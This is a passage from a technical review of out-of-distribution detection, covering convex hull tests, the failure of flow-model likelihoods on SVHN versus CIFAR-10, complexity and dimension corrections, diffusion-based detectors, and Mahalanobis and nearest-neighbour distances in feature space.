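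Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser (2021), in *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull*, proved a result that applies to any distribution. Cut the space in two with a flat boundary through a point, and choose the boundary that leaves the smallest possible probability on one side. That probability, α, is the point's halfspace depth. If N is the number of examples at which the point has at least an even chance of being inside the hull, then

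1/2 ≤ α · N ≤ 3d + 1.

Hull membership is therefore a rough measure of depth. The centre of a standard normal distribution has the maximum depth of 1/2 and needs only 2d examples to fall inside the hull, or 200 for d = 100. *Threshold for the expected measure of random polytopes* (2022) calculates that the depth of a point at distance r from the centre equals the probability that one standard normal number exceeds r. Genuine inputs lie at about r = 10, where the depth is 8 · 10^(−24), so they need at least 6 · 10^22 examples. As examples are added, the hull thus covers the empty centre of the thin shell long before it covers a typical genuine input.

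### Membership in a network's hidden coordinates

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022), a reply to Balestriero and colleagues, argues that they counted test inputs in the wrong coordinates. A network's features may lie on a curved, low-dimensional surface, and points between training examples on that surface can be outside the convex hull in feature space.

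Bonnasse-Gahot trained several classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in the layer before the output. For each classifier, he trained an autoencoder on the activations of that layer. The autoencoder compressed the activations into a few numbers and reconstructed them from those numbers. To see how many numbers were enough, he fed the reconstructed activations back into the classifier and measured its accuracy.

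The classifiers were about as accurate with four to eight numbers per image as with the original activations. Almost all test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images in these coordinates, compared with about half when sixteen numbers were used. The more accurate classifiers tended to need fewer numbers.

This shows that whether test inputs fall inside the hull depends on the coordinates. But the low dimension may only reflect how few numbers are needed to choose among ten classes, even if describing the images takes many more. An autoencoder that keeps only four to eight numbers may also discard whatever is odd about a foreign input, and Bonnasse-Gahot did not test any foreign inputs.

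Points on a circle illustrate the problem with both approaches. Suppose a thousand training examples are spread at random around a circle of radius 1. A new point from the same distribution is typically about 0.003 from its nearest training example, but every such point is outside the hull. An ideal autoencoder would replace the two coordinates with a single angle between 0° and 360°. About 99.8% of new points would then lie between the smallest and largest training angles, and so inside the hull in this coordinate.

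The input (0, 0.1) is close to the centre and could never come from the circle. It is inside the hull in the plane, and because its angle is 90°, it is also inside the hull in the autoencoder's coordinate. It passes both tests, although the nearest training example is about 0.9 away.

Checking the angle also fails if the training data has a gap. If all the training examples have angles between 0° and 90° or between 180° and 270°, an input on the circle at 135° is outside the training distribution, but its angle lies between those of training examples. In the plane it is outside the hull, but so are new inputs from the training distribution. Its distance from the nearest example, about 0.77, again distinguishes it from them.

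*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reconciles the two positions by treating most predictions outside the hull as interpolation along the data manifold. This describes the genuine points on the circle reasonably well, but it doesn't provide a test for foreign points, which may lie off the manifold.

### Accuracy inside and outside the hull

With sixteen numbers, about half of the test images were inside the hull, so Bonnasse-Gahot could compare how well hull membership and distance to the nearest training image predict whether the classifier labels an image correctly. He fitted a statistical model with both as predictors, and distance was the better one. Images close to a training image were more likely to be labeled correctly whether or not they were inside the hull, while the effect of membership varied between networks and data sets. The fully connected networks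 trained on CIFAR-10, which performed poorly, were an exception for some measures of distance.

Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, found similar results with models that predict energies and forces in groups of atoms. They described each atom's surroundings by their principal components, the directions in which the training data vary most. With two components, all the test points were inside the convex hull of the training data. With 10 to 20, almost none were, even for a small gold cluster that kept its structure throughout the simulation. The models needed those extra components to reach their best accuracy, so they were making good predictions outside the hull.

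Zeni and colleagues then used the distances from each test point to its nearest neighbours to estimate how densely the training examples surround it. The average error in the predicted forces rose as this density fell, although the relationship depended on the material and the model. This result and Bonnasse-Gahot's both come from test data similar to the training data, so they don't show how well distance or density would detect inputs unlike the training data.

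Whether a model can be accurate outside the hull also depends on the function it has to predict. If the true function is a straight line, two exact measurements are enough to predict it anywhere. *Into the danger zone* (Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang, 2026) proves guarantees for a much broader class of very smooth functions of many variables. If the function becomes smoother in its later coordinates, reliable predictions are possible over increasingly large ranges of those coordinates. Hull membership depends only on the inputs, so it can't be used to tell whether the function is smooth enough.

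### When membership is informative

The hull can still be useful when there are few dimensions. *Everything all at once* (2025) applies it to seven variables describing people's pesticide exposure. To estimate the effect of lower exposure, researchers have to shift each person's values, and the shifted values may be unlike any in the data. One measure of this extrapolation is the distance from the shifted point to the hull, divided by the length of the shift. A shift of 10 units that ends 0.5 units outside the hull scores 0.05, below the 0.1 limit some researchers have set for minimal extrapolation.

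By contrast, *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) warns that in high dimensions the hull test classifies most points as out-of-distribution. A user can check for this by computing the share of training examples that lie outside the hull of the others. If training examples and new in-distribution inputs are exchangeable, this share estimates the test's false alarm rate, because the probability that a new input falls outside the hull of n examples equals the expected share of n + 1 examples that lie outside the hull of the others.

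An input outside the convex hull of the training data is unusual and deserves suspicion if only 3% of test inputs fall outside it, but not if nearly all of them do. In either case, an input inside the hull may still be far from every training example. Barbiero and colleagues warned of this when they proposed the test, noting that a model may predict better just outside the hull, near training examples, than in a sparse region inside it.

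## Experiments with models that estimate probability density

A density model can give a low score to inputs in a sparse region inside the convex hull, while a hull test accepts every input inside the hull. In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed that a network should not make predictions for inputs with low density. This long seemed impractical for images because nobody could fit a good density in thousands of dimensions. Neural networks made that possible in the 2010s, and researchers could then test the idea.

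### How a normalizing flow computes a likelihood

A normalizing flow is a network that converts an image into a list of equally many numbers, its latent vector, by an invertible function f. Training adjusts f until the latent vectors of the training images resemble draws from a standard normal distribution. To generate an image, one draws standard normal numbers and applies the inverse of f. The density of an image x follows from the rule for changing coordinates:

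log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

Here p_z is the standard normal density, and the determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume near x.

With 3,072 coordinates, the determinant of an arbitrary function takes too long to compute. Many flows therefore use coupling layers, which change half of the coordinates and copy the rest. With two coordinates, such a layer computes

z₁ = e^(s(x₂)) · x₁ + t(x₂), z₂ = x₂,

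where s and t are neural networks. The layer is easy to invert, because z₂ gives x₂, from which one can compute s and t and solve for x₁. It stretches volume by e^s. Suppose x = (1, 2), and that for x₂ = 2 the networks return a stretch of 2 and a shift of −1. Then z = (1, 2), whose standard normal log density is −4.34, and adding log 2 gives log p(x) = −3.64. A full flow stacks many layers, shuffles the coordinates between them and adds up the logarithms of the stretches. The result is the model's exact density, though the model itself may be wrong.

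Researchers usually take the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divide it by the number of coordinates, and report the result in bits per dimension. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

### House numbers with a higher likelihood than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a version of the flow model Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihood of the house-number images in SVHN. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and the house-number images averaged 2.39. Over 3,072 dimensions the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house-number image had around 10^994 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

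The same wrong ranking appeared with handwritten digits under a model trained on clothing pictures, and with house numbers under models trained on celebrity faces (CelebA) and on ImageNet. It also appeared with two other kinds of model: a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, and a variational autoencoder, which only approximates the likelihood. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and the ranking was wrong throughout training.

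Kim and colleagues cite a later test in which Glow's likelihood had an AUROC of 0.064 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Newer models have the same problem. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained a flow by flow matching, a recent method that moves noise to images along continuous paths, and got an AUROC of 0.105. They also tried WAIC, which lowers an input's score if several models disagree about its likelihood. It reached only 0.332 because the five models disagreed about as much on genuine images as on foreign ones.

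Reversing a detector's ranking, so that it rejects images with a high likelihood, would raise an AUROC of 0.064 to 0.936, but it would ruin a detector that already ranks images correctly. The flow that Bomatter and colleagues trained on house numbers had an AUROC of 0.980 on CIFAR-10 images, which reversal would lower to 0.020. To decide whether to reverse the ranking, a user would have to know in advance which kind of foreign image to expect.

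Nalisnick and colleagues found a simple property that predicts the direction. They approximated the log likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image, which is similar for CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For a flow that stretches volume equally everywhere, the average log likelihood of SVHN then exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by

½ · (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the latent numbers. The three figures show how much more the red, green and blue values vary in CIFAR-10, summed over pixels, and the α's depend on the trained weights. Squares can't be negative, so no amount of training reverses the sign. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance. Fading images towards grey, which reduces the variance, also raised their likelihood.

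The quadratic approximation is crude, and in the ordinary Glow most of SVHN's density advantage came from the stretching term, which this calculation holds constant. However, a flow with constant stretching also assigned higher density to SVHN in experiments.

### The typical set

The log density of a standard normal distribution is a constant minus half the squared distance from the origin. With 3,072 coordinates, it is therefore about 1,536 higher at the origin than at a typical sample in the thin shell, even though samples practically never fall near the origin. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suspected that something similar happens with images of house numbers, which models trained on CIFAR-10 give a high density but never generate.

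Their remedy is to reject likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. The test computes

| −log p(x) − H |,

where H is the average of −log p over the training images, and rejects x if the result exceeds a limit set with held-out genuine images. They designed the test for batches, but it also works on a single input. For the normal distribution it is very sharp. The log density of genuine samples has a standard deviation of only 39, so the origin is 39 standard deviations too likely.

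Photographs vary much more. Bomatter and colleagues used the test to tell CIFAR-10 images from SVHN images and got an AUROC of 0.790, far better than 0.105 but well short of a perfect 1. Some CIFAR-10 images of objects on plain backgrounds had higher likelihoods than any of the SVHN house numbers, and the test rated them as the furthest outside the training distribution, even though they were genuine CIFAR-10 images.

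Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot detect foreign images with ordinary likelihoods. With CelebA as the foreign source, the AUROC was 0.421, because the faces' likelihoods clustered within the range of the photographs' likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues' objection also applies here. They argue that house numbers probably have zero density under the true distribution of the photographs. If they are right, a better model would give house numbers a low likelihood, and the typical set would not be needed to explain a high one.

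### Image complexity

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compared the likelihoods that one Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to many kinds of image. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, followed by drawings and digits on black backgrounds. Traffic signs ranked near the bottom, and random noise had the lowest likelihood.

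To vary complexity alone, they took images of random noise and averaged them over blocks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels, the last of which leaves one flat colour. The likelihood rose as the blocks grew, although none of these images resembles a photograph. Bomatter and colleagues' results on altered CIFAR-10 photographs are consistent with this. The likelihood detected added noise perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but blurred (0.20) and low-contrast (0.19) versions usually had a higher likelihood than the originals.

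Serrà and colleagues measured complexity by the size L(x) of an image after lossless compression, in bits per dimension. For models trained on CIFAR-10, its correlation with the log likelihood was stronger than −0.9. They therefore proposed the score

S(x) = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x),

with high values counting as foreign. Suppose a flow needs 3.5 bits per dimension for a photograph and the compressor needs 4.5, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.7. The likelihood favours the house number, but S is −1.0 for the photograph and −0.3 for the house number, which is the right order. A compressor implicitly assigns a probability of 2^(−bits) to every image, so S compares two probability models and the compressor serves as the background distribution.

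With Glow, this raised the AUROC from 0.083 to 0.950 for SVHN and from 0.001 to 1.000 for MNIST. It helped less with CIFAR-100, which contains the same sort of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in different classes. There the AUROC rose from 0.582 to 0.736. Even 0.736 overstates how well the method separates the two datasets, because Serrà and colleagues compared images from other datasets with the training images, and CIFAR-10's own test images scored 0.618 by the same comparison.

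The correction also did badly on dataset pairs outside the original experiments. When Bomatter and colleagues trained a flow on CelebA and tested it on SVHN, the corrected score had an AUROC of 0.077, worse than the 0.179 of the likelihood alone. The flow's advantage over the compressor was evidently larger on SVHN's house numbers than on the faces it was trained on. So complexity accounts for much of the ranking, but subtracting a compressed size is not a reliable way to remove its effect.

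### Backgrounds and neighbouring pixels

Ren and colleagues proposed in 2019 that backgrounds dominate the likelihood. Most of the pixels in a picture of a digit are black, for example, so a model can assign it a high likelihood without any regard to the digit. Suppose the density factors into one part for the background and another for the object. A second model, trained on randomly altered images, should learn the background about as well as the first but know little of the objects. In the ratio of the two densities the background then cancels, leaving

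p(object) / p₂(object).

Serrà and colleagues point out that this method works only if both models capture the background equally well. Someone also has to choose how much to alter the images.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) tested the ratio with a flow in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. When the flow was trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio raised the AUROC for detecting SVHN from 0.063 to 0.299, which is still worse than chance. When the flow was trained on SVHN, the ratio lowered the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 from 0.987 to 0.302. Ren and colleagues had used PixelCNNs, so this does not refute their results, but it does show that the method doesn't carry over to every model.

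Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2020 that flows learn mostly how neighbouring pixels relate, whatever the picture shows. A very simple model illustrates how that could produce the failure. It predicts each pixel from the one on its left, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation matches the training data. Suppose neighbouring pixels typically differ by 10 brightness levels in photographs and by 5 in house numbers. Under the model fitted to photographs, the error term of the log density averages

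−½ · 10²/10² = −0.5 for photographs, −½ · 5²/10² = −0.125 for house numbers.

In a model fitted to photographs, the log density of house numbers averages 0.375 nats per pixel value higher than that of photographs. This is 0.54 bits per dimension, about half the gap measured with Glow. In a model fitted to house numbers, photographs average −½ · 10²/5² = −2 and house numbers −0.5, so the model ranks them correctly. This would explain why the failure occurs in only one direction. It also agrees with the findings on variance and complexity, since smooth images vary less and compress better.

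If local correlations cause the problem, it should shrink when a flow models features from a pretrained network instead of pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues reported such an improvement. Kim and colleagues found that a flow beat six other neural detectors on nine of ten sets of image or text features. These included features from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but the flow's AUROC was 0.95 on the former and only 0.58 on the latter, so suitable features don't guarantee good detection.

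### High density in a tiny volume

A model can give house numbers a high density and yet never generate one. Local correlations may explain the high density, but they don't explain how both can be true. Kamkari and colleagues show how this can happen using a mixture of two normal distributions in three dimensions. The first has weight 1 − δ and represents the genuine data. It has width σ in two directions and a much smaller width ε in the third, so it is shaped like a thin disc. The second has a tiny weight δ and represents the foreign data. It has width σ in one direction and ε in the other two, so it is shaped like a needle, and it lies far from the disc.

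The density at the centre of a normal distribution is its weight divided by (2π)^(3/2) and by the product of its widths. So

p(centre of disc) ≈ (1 − δ) / ((2π)^(3/2) · σ²ε),

p(centre of needle) ≈ δ / ((2π)^(3/2) · σε²),

and the needle's density is higher by a factor of about δσ/ε. With σ = 1, ε = 10^(−4) and δ = 10^(−3), this factor is 10. Yet the needle holds only a thousandth of the probability, because its volume is 10,000 times smaller, and the model generates a point from it once in a thousand draws.

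The contrast grows with the number of dimensions, because each direction in which the foreign data are thin and the genuine data are wide multiplies the ratio of foreign to genuine density by another factor of σ/ε. With ten such directions, a weight of δ = 10^(−30) still gives the foreign data 10^10 times the density of the genuine data, yet no one would ever see the model generate any of it.

This also explains why models can assign high density to simple images from outside the training distribution. Simple images take fewer numbers to describe, so they lie on a surface of lower dimension, where a tiny amount of probability produces a high density. Complex images from outside the distribution would need so much probability to reach a comparable density that the model would start to generate them.

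Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang and colleagues that house numbers and CIFAR-10 don't overlap, but they deny that a poor fit causes the high likelihoods, since foreign images can have a higher likelihood than images the model itself generates. The two positions are closer than they seem, because if the true density of house numbers is zero, δ is an estimation error. The mixture shows how small an error is enough to produce such likelihoods.

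A detector can recognise such a needle by its local intrinsic dimension, the number of directions in which the model's density spreads out around an input. This is 2 near the disc and 1 near the needle. A foreign input has no neighbouring examples from which to estimate the dimension, so Kamkari and colleagues compute it from the model. For a flow, they change the latent vector slightly and count the independent directions in which the image changes by more than a threshold. They choose the threshold so that the counts on training images match a conventional estimate from neighbours. The dimension can also be computed from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise. When a little noise moves an image off the surface, the model's corrections point back towards it. The directions missing from those corrections lie along the surface, and their number is the dimension.

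The detector then uses one threshold for the likelihood and another for the local intrinsic dimension. It accepts an input only if both are high, so it rejects inputs with a high likelihood but a low local intrinsic dimension. The table gives AUROCs for one type of flow.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
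| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

With a diffusion model, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.064 to 0.944. The complexity correction did much worse than the plain likelihood in the last two rows. Earlier comparisons had often left those cases out as too easy.

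The two-threshold column has an advantage, however, because Kamkari and colleagues use foreign examples to choose the thresholds. Many pairs of thresholds accept 95% of genuine inputs, and they count the pair that rejects the most foreign ones. Since one option is to ignore the dimension, the method can never score below the likelihood on this measure. This advantage doesn't explain a rise from 0.063 to 0.936, which requires the dimension to carry real information, but a user who has to fix both thresholds beforehand should expect a lower score. Bomatter and colleagues add that the computation is prohibitively slow for modern flow-matching models.

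### Tables of measurements

Most of this evidence comes from images. Kim and colleagues asked whether the failure also occurs in tabular data, where each example is a row of separate measurements. They start from an identity that holds for any two distributions. Let P be the genuine distribution, Q the foreign one and P_θ the model. The entropy H(Q) is the average of −log q under Q, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P_θ) is the average of log q − log p_θ. The two add up to the average of −log p_θ under Q, so the average log likelihood of foreign inputs is −H(Q) − D(Q‖P_θ). In the same way, that of genuine inputs is −H(P) − D(P‖P_θ). The genuine inputs therefore lead by

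D(Q‖P_θ) − D(P‖P_θ) + H(Q) − H(P).

For a perfect model, the second term is zero. Foreign inputs then have a higher average log-likelihood than genuine ones exactly when H(P) − H(Q), which measures how much more varied the genuine data are, exceeds D(Q‖P), which measures how much the two distributions differ. In the earlier example, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, the entropies differ by 2.30 and the divergence is 1.81, so the average log-likelihood of the genuine numbers is about 0.50 lower.

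More dimensions make this worse. If the foreign data's standard deviation is 0.9 instead of 0.1, a single coordinate gives an AUROC of 0.47, close to chance. The average deficit grows in proportion to the number of independent coordinates, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. With 100 coordinates the AUROC is about 0.15, and with 3,072 it is practically zero. Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this for independent coordinates and independent blocks of coordinates.

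Tabular data sets usually have fewer than 100 columns, and their columns tend to be less correlated than pixels. On 47 such data sets, a simple flow had a mean AUROC of 0.86, the highest of 14 detectors. It fell below 0.5 on only one, a data set about yeast, where its AUROC of 0.47 was still far above the 0.06 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Eight of the other 13 detectors were also below 0.5 on the yeast data, so it seems to be hard for detectors in general. Kim and colleagues chose each detector's settings by its average AUROC on these same data sets, which makes all the figures somewhat optimistic.

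One experiment tested the role of dimension directly by reducing images to a limited number of approximately independent components and training a flow on them. The table gives the AUROC of the flow's likelihood.

| Trained on | Foreign images | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
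| CelebA | SVHN | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

With fewer components, the AUROC moved towards 0.5 in every row, rising in the first three and falling in the last three. This is what one would expect if each component adds a little evidence, which is wrong in the first three rows and right in the others. The AUROC stayed below 0.5 in the first three rows, so the experiment supports the view that high dimension amplifies the failure, but not that it causes it. The results also don't support reducing the dimension as a cure.

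The identity also suggests making foreign inputs more varied, which raises H(Q). In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) perturbs each input before it enters the flow, more strongly the less it resembles a stored set of training examples. This corrected the ranking on standard benchmarks, even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, which suggests that most of the detection comes from the comparison with stored examples.

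More pixels can also cause false alarms, through errors in the model. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, 2026) uses probabilistic circuits, which build a distribution from sums and products of simpler ones. These circuits give exact probabilities for parts of an image as well as the whole. The paper's test compares the average of many of these probabilities over a batch with the average that the circuit predicts, and computes its threshold from the circuit alone, without held-out genuine images.

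The test's target false alarm rate was 5%. On batches of 1,000 samples from the circuit itself, at 7 by 7 pixels, the actual rate was 6.5%. On batches of real handwritten digits, it was 17.8% at that size and 82.3% at the full 28 by 28. Bhumika K and colleagues attribute the increase to more pixels being harder to model. An error in the model that hardly affects the score of one image can be obvious in the average of 1,000, because weak evidence accumulates over a batch. The problem is therefore much smaller for single images, and setting the threshold with real held-out data, as conformal p-values do, avoids it.

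### Detectors built on diffusion models

Diffusion models now produce excellent images, but their likelihoods are no better for detecting inputs from outside the training distribution. Li and colleagues report that a Diffusion Transformer, a diffusion model with the architecture used for language models, can fail catastrophically at this task. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) tested all 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA and found that the diffusion likelihood had an average AUROC of 0.584. Most current diffusion-based detectors therefore use outputs of the model other than its likelihood.

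One option is to add noise to an image, let the model remove it, and measure how far the result is from the original. The hope is that a model trained on photographs restores photographs better than anything else. Javid and colleagues prove that this can fail even with a perfect model. In a one-dimensional version of their example, genuine inputs are either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and every foreign input is 0. Add normal noise with standard deviation β. For a noisy value y, the restoration with the smallest expected squared error is

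tanh(y/β²),

the average of −1 and 1, weighted by how probable each is given y. With heavy noise, β = 3, the noisy value reveals little about which of the two it came from, so the restoration stays near 0. The average squared error is then about 0.9 for genuine inputs and 0.09 for foreign ones, the wrong way round. With light noise, β = 0.3, genuine inputs are restored almost perfectly while foreign ones have an error of about 0.77.

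The remaining uncertainty about the original is higher for foreign inputs than for genuine ones at both noise levels. Given y, the original's variance is 1 − tanh²(y/β²), which averages 0.91 for foreign and 0.90 for genuine inputs under heavy noise, and 0.23 and almost 0 under light noise. This variance is proportional to the slope of the restoration, so one can measure it by changing the noisy input slightly and seeing how much the output changes. Javid and colleagues instead measure the response in an inner layer, reasoning that later layers may weaken it, and combine it with the restoration error. They choose the layer, noise levels and weights using only genuine images.

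| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPath | Speed and curvature of the path from image to noise | 0.784 | 0.29 |
| DDPM-OOD | Restoration error | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| EigenScore | Uncertainty about the original image | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | Restoration error and response of an inner layer | 0.897 | 0.28 |

Scores varied widely between dataset pairs, which the averages do not show. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the foreign source, DUO scored 0.986. For CIFAR-100 against CelebA, it scored only 0.544, while DiffPath scored 0.887. DiffPath scored only 0.328 for SVHN against CelebA. For CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the highest score from any detector was DUO's 0.657.

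Bomatter and colleagues test a flow's latent vector. If an image comes from the training distribution and the flow is accurate, its 3,072 latent numbers should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A single image therefore supplies many numbers to test. One statistic measures how far their mean, spread and shape are from those of a standard normal distribution, and another measures repeating patterns, which independent numbers would not have. The detector uses whichever result is more unusual.

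This test reached an AUROC of 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.105 for the same flow's likelihood. For the flow trained on CelebA, it raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.179 to 0.986. The test works less well on genuine photographs with large plain areas, because the flow fails to turn those areas into proper noise. It was also much weaker on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, with an AUROC of 0.671.

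Results on that last pair depend heavily on how researchers make the images the same size. CelebA images are larger than CIFAR-10 images, so researchers can either shrink the CelebA images or enlarge the CIFAR-10 ones. Enlarging the CIFAR-10 images blurs them, and a detector can then separate the two sets by sharpness alone. Bomatter and colleagues cite a test by DiffPath's developers in which the method's AUROC was 0.999 with enlarged CIFAR-10 images and 0.502 with shrunken CelebA images.

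## Experiments with distances in a network's feature space

Using a density model requires training a second network. Many detectors avoid this by using numbers the classifier already computes, either its output or the features in the layer before the output.

### Scores from the output

The simplest detector rejects inputs for which the largest softmax share is low. But the shares depend only on the differences between the logits, the numbers that softmax turns into shares. Suppose a photograph of a dog has logits of 10, 4 and 4, and an X-ray has 6, 0 and 0. The largest share is 99.5% for both, so the detector can't tell them apart. The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits z_c:

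E(x) = log Σ exp(z_c).

The energy is 10.0 for the dog and 6.0 for the X-ray, though some papers reverse the sign. In *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Ghosal, Sun and Li (2024) tested both scores on a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, using six image datasets other than CIFAR-100. The average FPR95 was 77.6% for the largest share and 57.1% for the energy.

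Neither score has to fall as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a very common type of network, confidence almost always becomes high far from the data. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region, as *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, it computes a function of the form

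f(x) = Vx + a.

A straight line leading away from the data eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the fastest growth, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows without limit, and the largest share approaches 100%. With two classes and a gap equal to half the distance travelled, the largest share is 73% at a distance of 2 and 99.995% at 20. The energy has the same problem whenever the largest logit keeps growing.

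Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image can't be arbitrarily far from the training data, and the theorem doesn't imply that a classifier will be confident about any particular X-ray. For images, Hein and colleagues propose a training method that searches around points away from the data for the most confident prediction and trains the network to be less confident there. This reduced confidence far from the data without harming accuracy on the original task. The survey notes that enforcing low confidence everywhere outside the training distribution would take very many samples.

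### Mahalanobis distance

Distance detectors use the feature vector h, which typically has between a few hundred and about two thousand coordinates. The Mahalanobis detector computes the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary together within classes. It then measures the distance to the nearest class:

d(h) = min over c of √((h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)).

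When features are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance measures each feature's deviation from the mean in standard deviations. If one feature has a standard deviation of 3 and another of 0.5, a deviation of 3 counts as 1 in the first feature and 6 in the second.

The covariance matrix Σ is hard to estimate. For 2,048 features it has about 2.1 million distinct entries, but Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) point out in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance* that there are usually only 1,000 to 5,000 examples per class. With fewer examples than features, the estimated matrix has no inverse. Even with 5,000 examples of 2,000 independent features whose true variance is 1, the estimated variance ranges from about 0.14 to 2.7 depending on the direction. The detector weights each direction by the inverse of this estimate, which is about 7 for a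 variance of 0.14, so it gives the most weight to directions in which the training examples happened to vary least.

Maciejewski and colleagues simulated this case. By the usual formulas, a typical training point lies about 45 from the estimated mean, and a new point from the same distribution lies about 58 from it. They conclude that the detector can recognise foreign points only if they lie more than about 62 from the mean, or about 50 with 20,000 examples. The gap between training points and new points from the same distribution is harmless if the threshold is set using held-out examples. The detector does lose power, but the loss seems smaller than their results suggest. For foreign points shifted by 8 units, their measure of separation rose from 39 with 5,000 examples to 154 with 50,000. That measure is a test statistic, and using ten times as many test points would alone raise it to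 about 123. The corresponding AUROC rises only from about 0.71 to 0.75.

The damage is much worse when the number of examples is close to the number of features. In another simulation, with 2,000 dimensions and two classes of 1,000 examples each, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of about 0.5. The local outlier factor, which needs no covariance matrix, scored above 0.8. With 10,000 examples per class, the two detectors' scores were much closer.

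A common remedy is to use one covariance matrix for all classes, which leaves more examples for estimating each entry. Another is to keep only the variance of each feature and ignore correlations. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these remedies on two networks and obtained the following AUROCs.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Euclidean | Variances only | Shared covariance | Covariance per class | Local outlier factor |
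|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.930 | 0.866 | 0.911 | 0.893 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.859 | 0.872 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.752 | 0.859 | 0.818 | 0.813 | 0.835 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.733 | 0.698 | 0.657 | 0.694 | 0.734 |

No distance was best in every row. Plain Euclidean distance, which needs no variance estimates, beat the shared-covariance distance in three of the four.

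### Nearest neighbours and unit length

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) makes no assumption about the shape of the classes. Its detector works as follows:

1. Compute the features of every training image and divide each vector by its length.
2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Sort the training vectors by their distance from the new one and take the k-th smallest distance, r_k.
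4. Reject the input if r_k exceeds a threshold, usually the one that accepts 95% of genuine inputs.

Ghosal and colleagues used the distance to the k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. Using the k-th neighbour instead of the first prevents one odd training image from making an input from outside the distribution appear to lie within it. Search software can find the neighbours in milliseconds, even among billions of images.

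After the division in the first step, only the direction of a feature vector affects the distance. Two vectors at an angle θ are √(2 − 2cos θ) apart, so the distance is 0 when they point in the same direction and 1.41 when they are at a right angle.

To see why this helps, suppose the dogs in the training set have an average feature vector of (10, 0), and their vectors vary a lot in length but little in direction. An unusually clear photograph has the vector (17, 0), which is 7 from the mean. An X-ray activates the features only weakly and has the vector (4, 3), which is 6.7 from the mean, so it counts as more typical than the clear photograph. When the vectors are scaled to unit length, the clear photograph and the mean both become (1, 0), while the X-ray becomes (0.8, 0.6), which is 0.63 from them.

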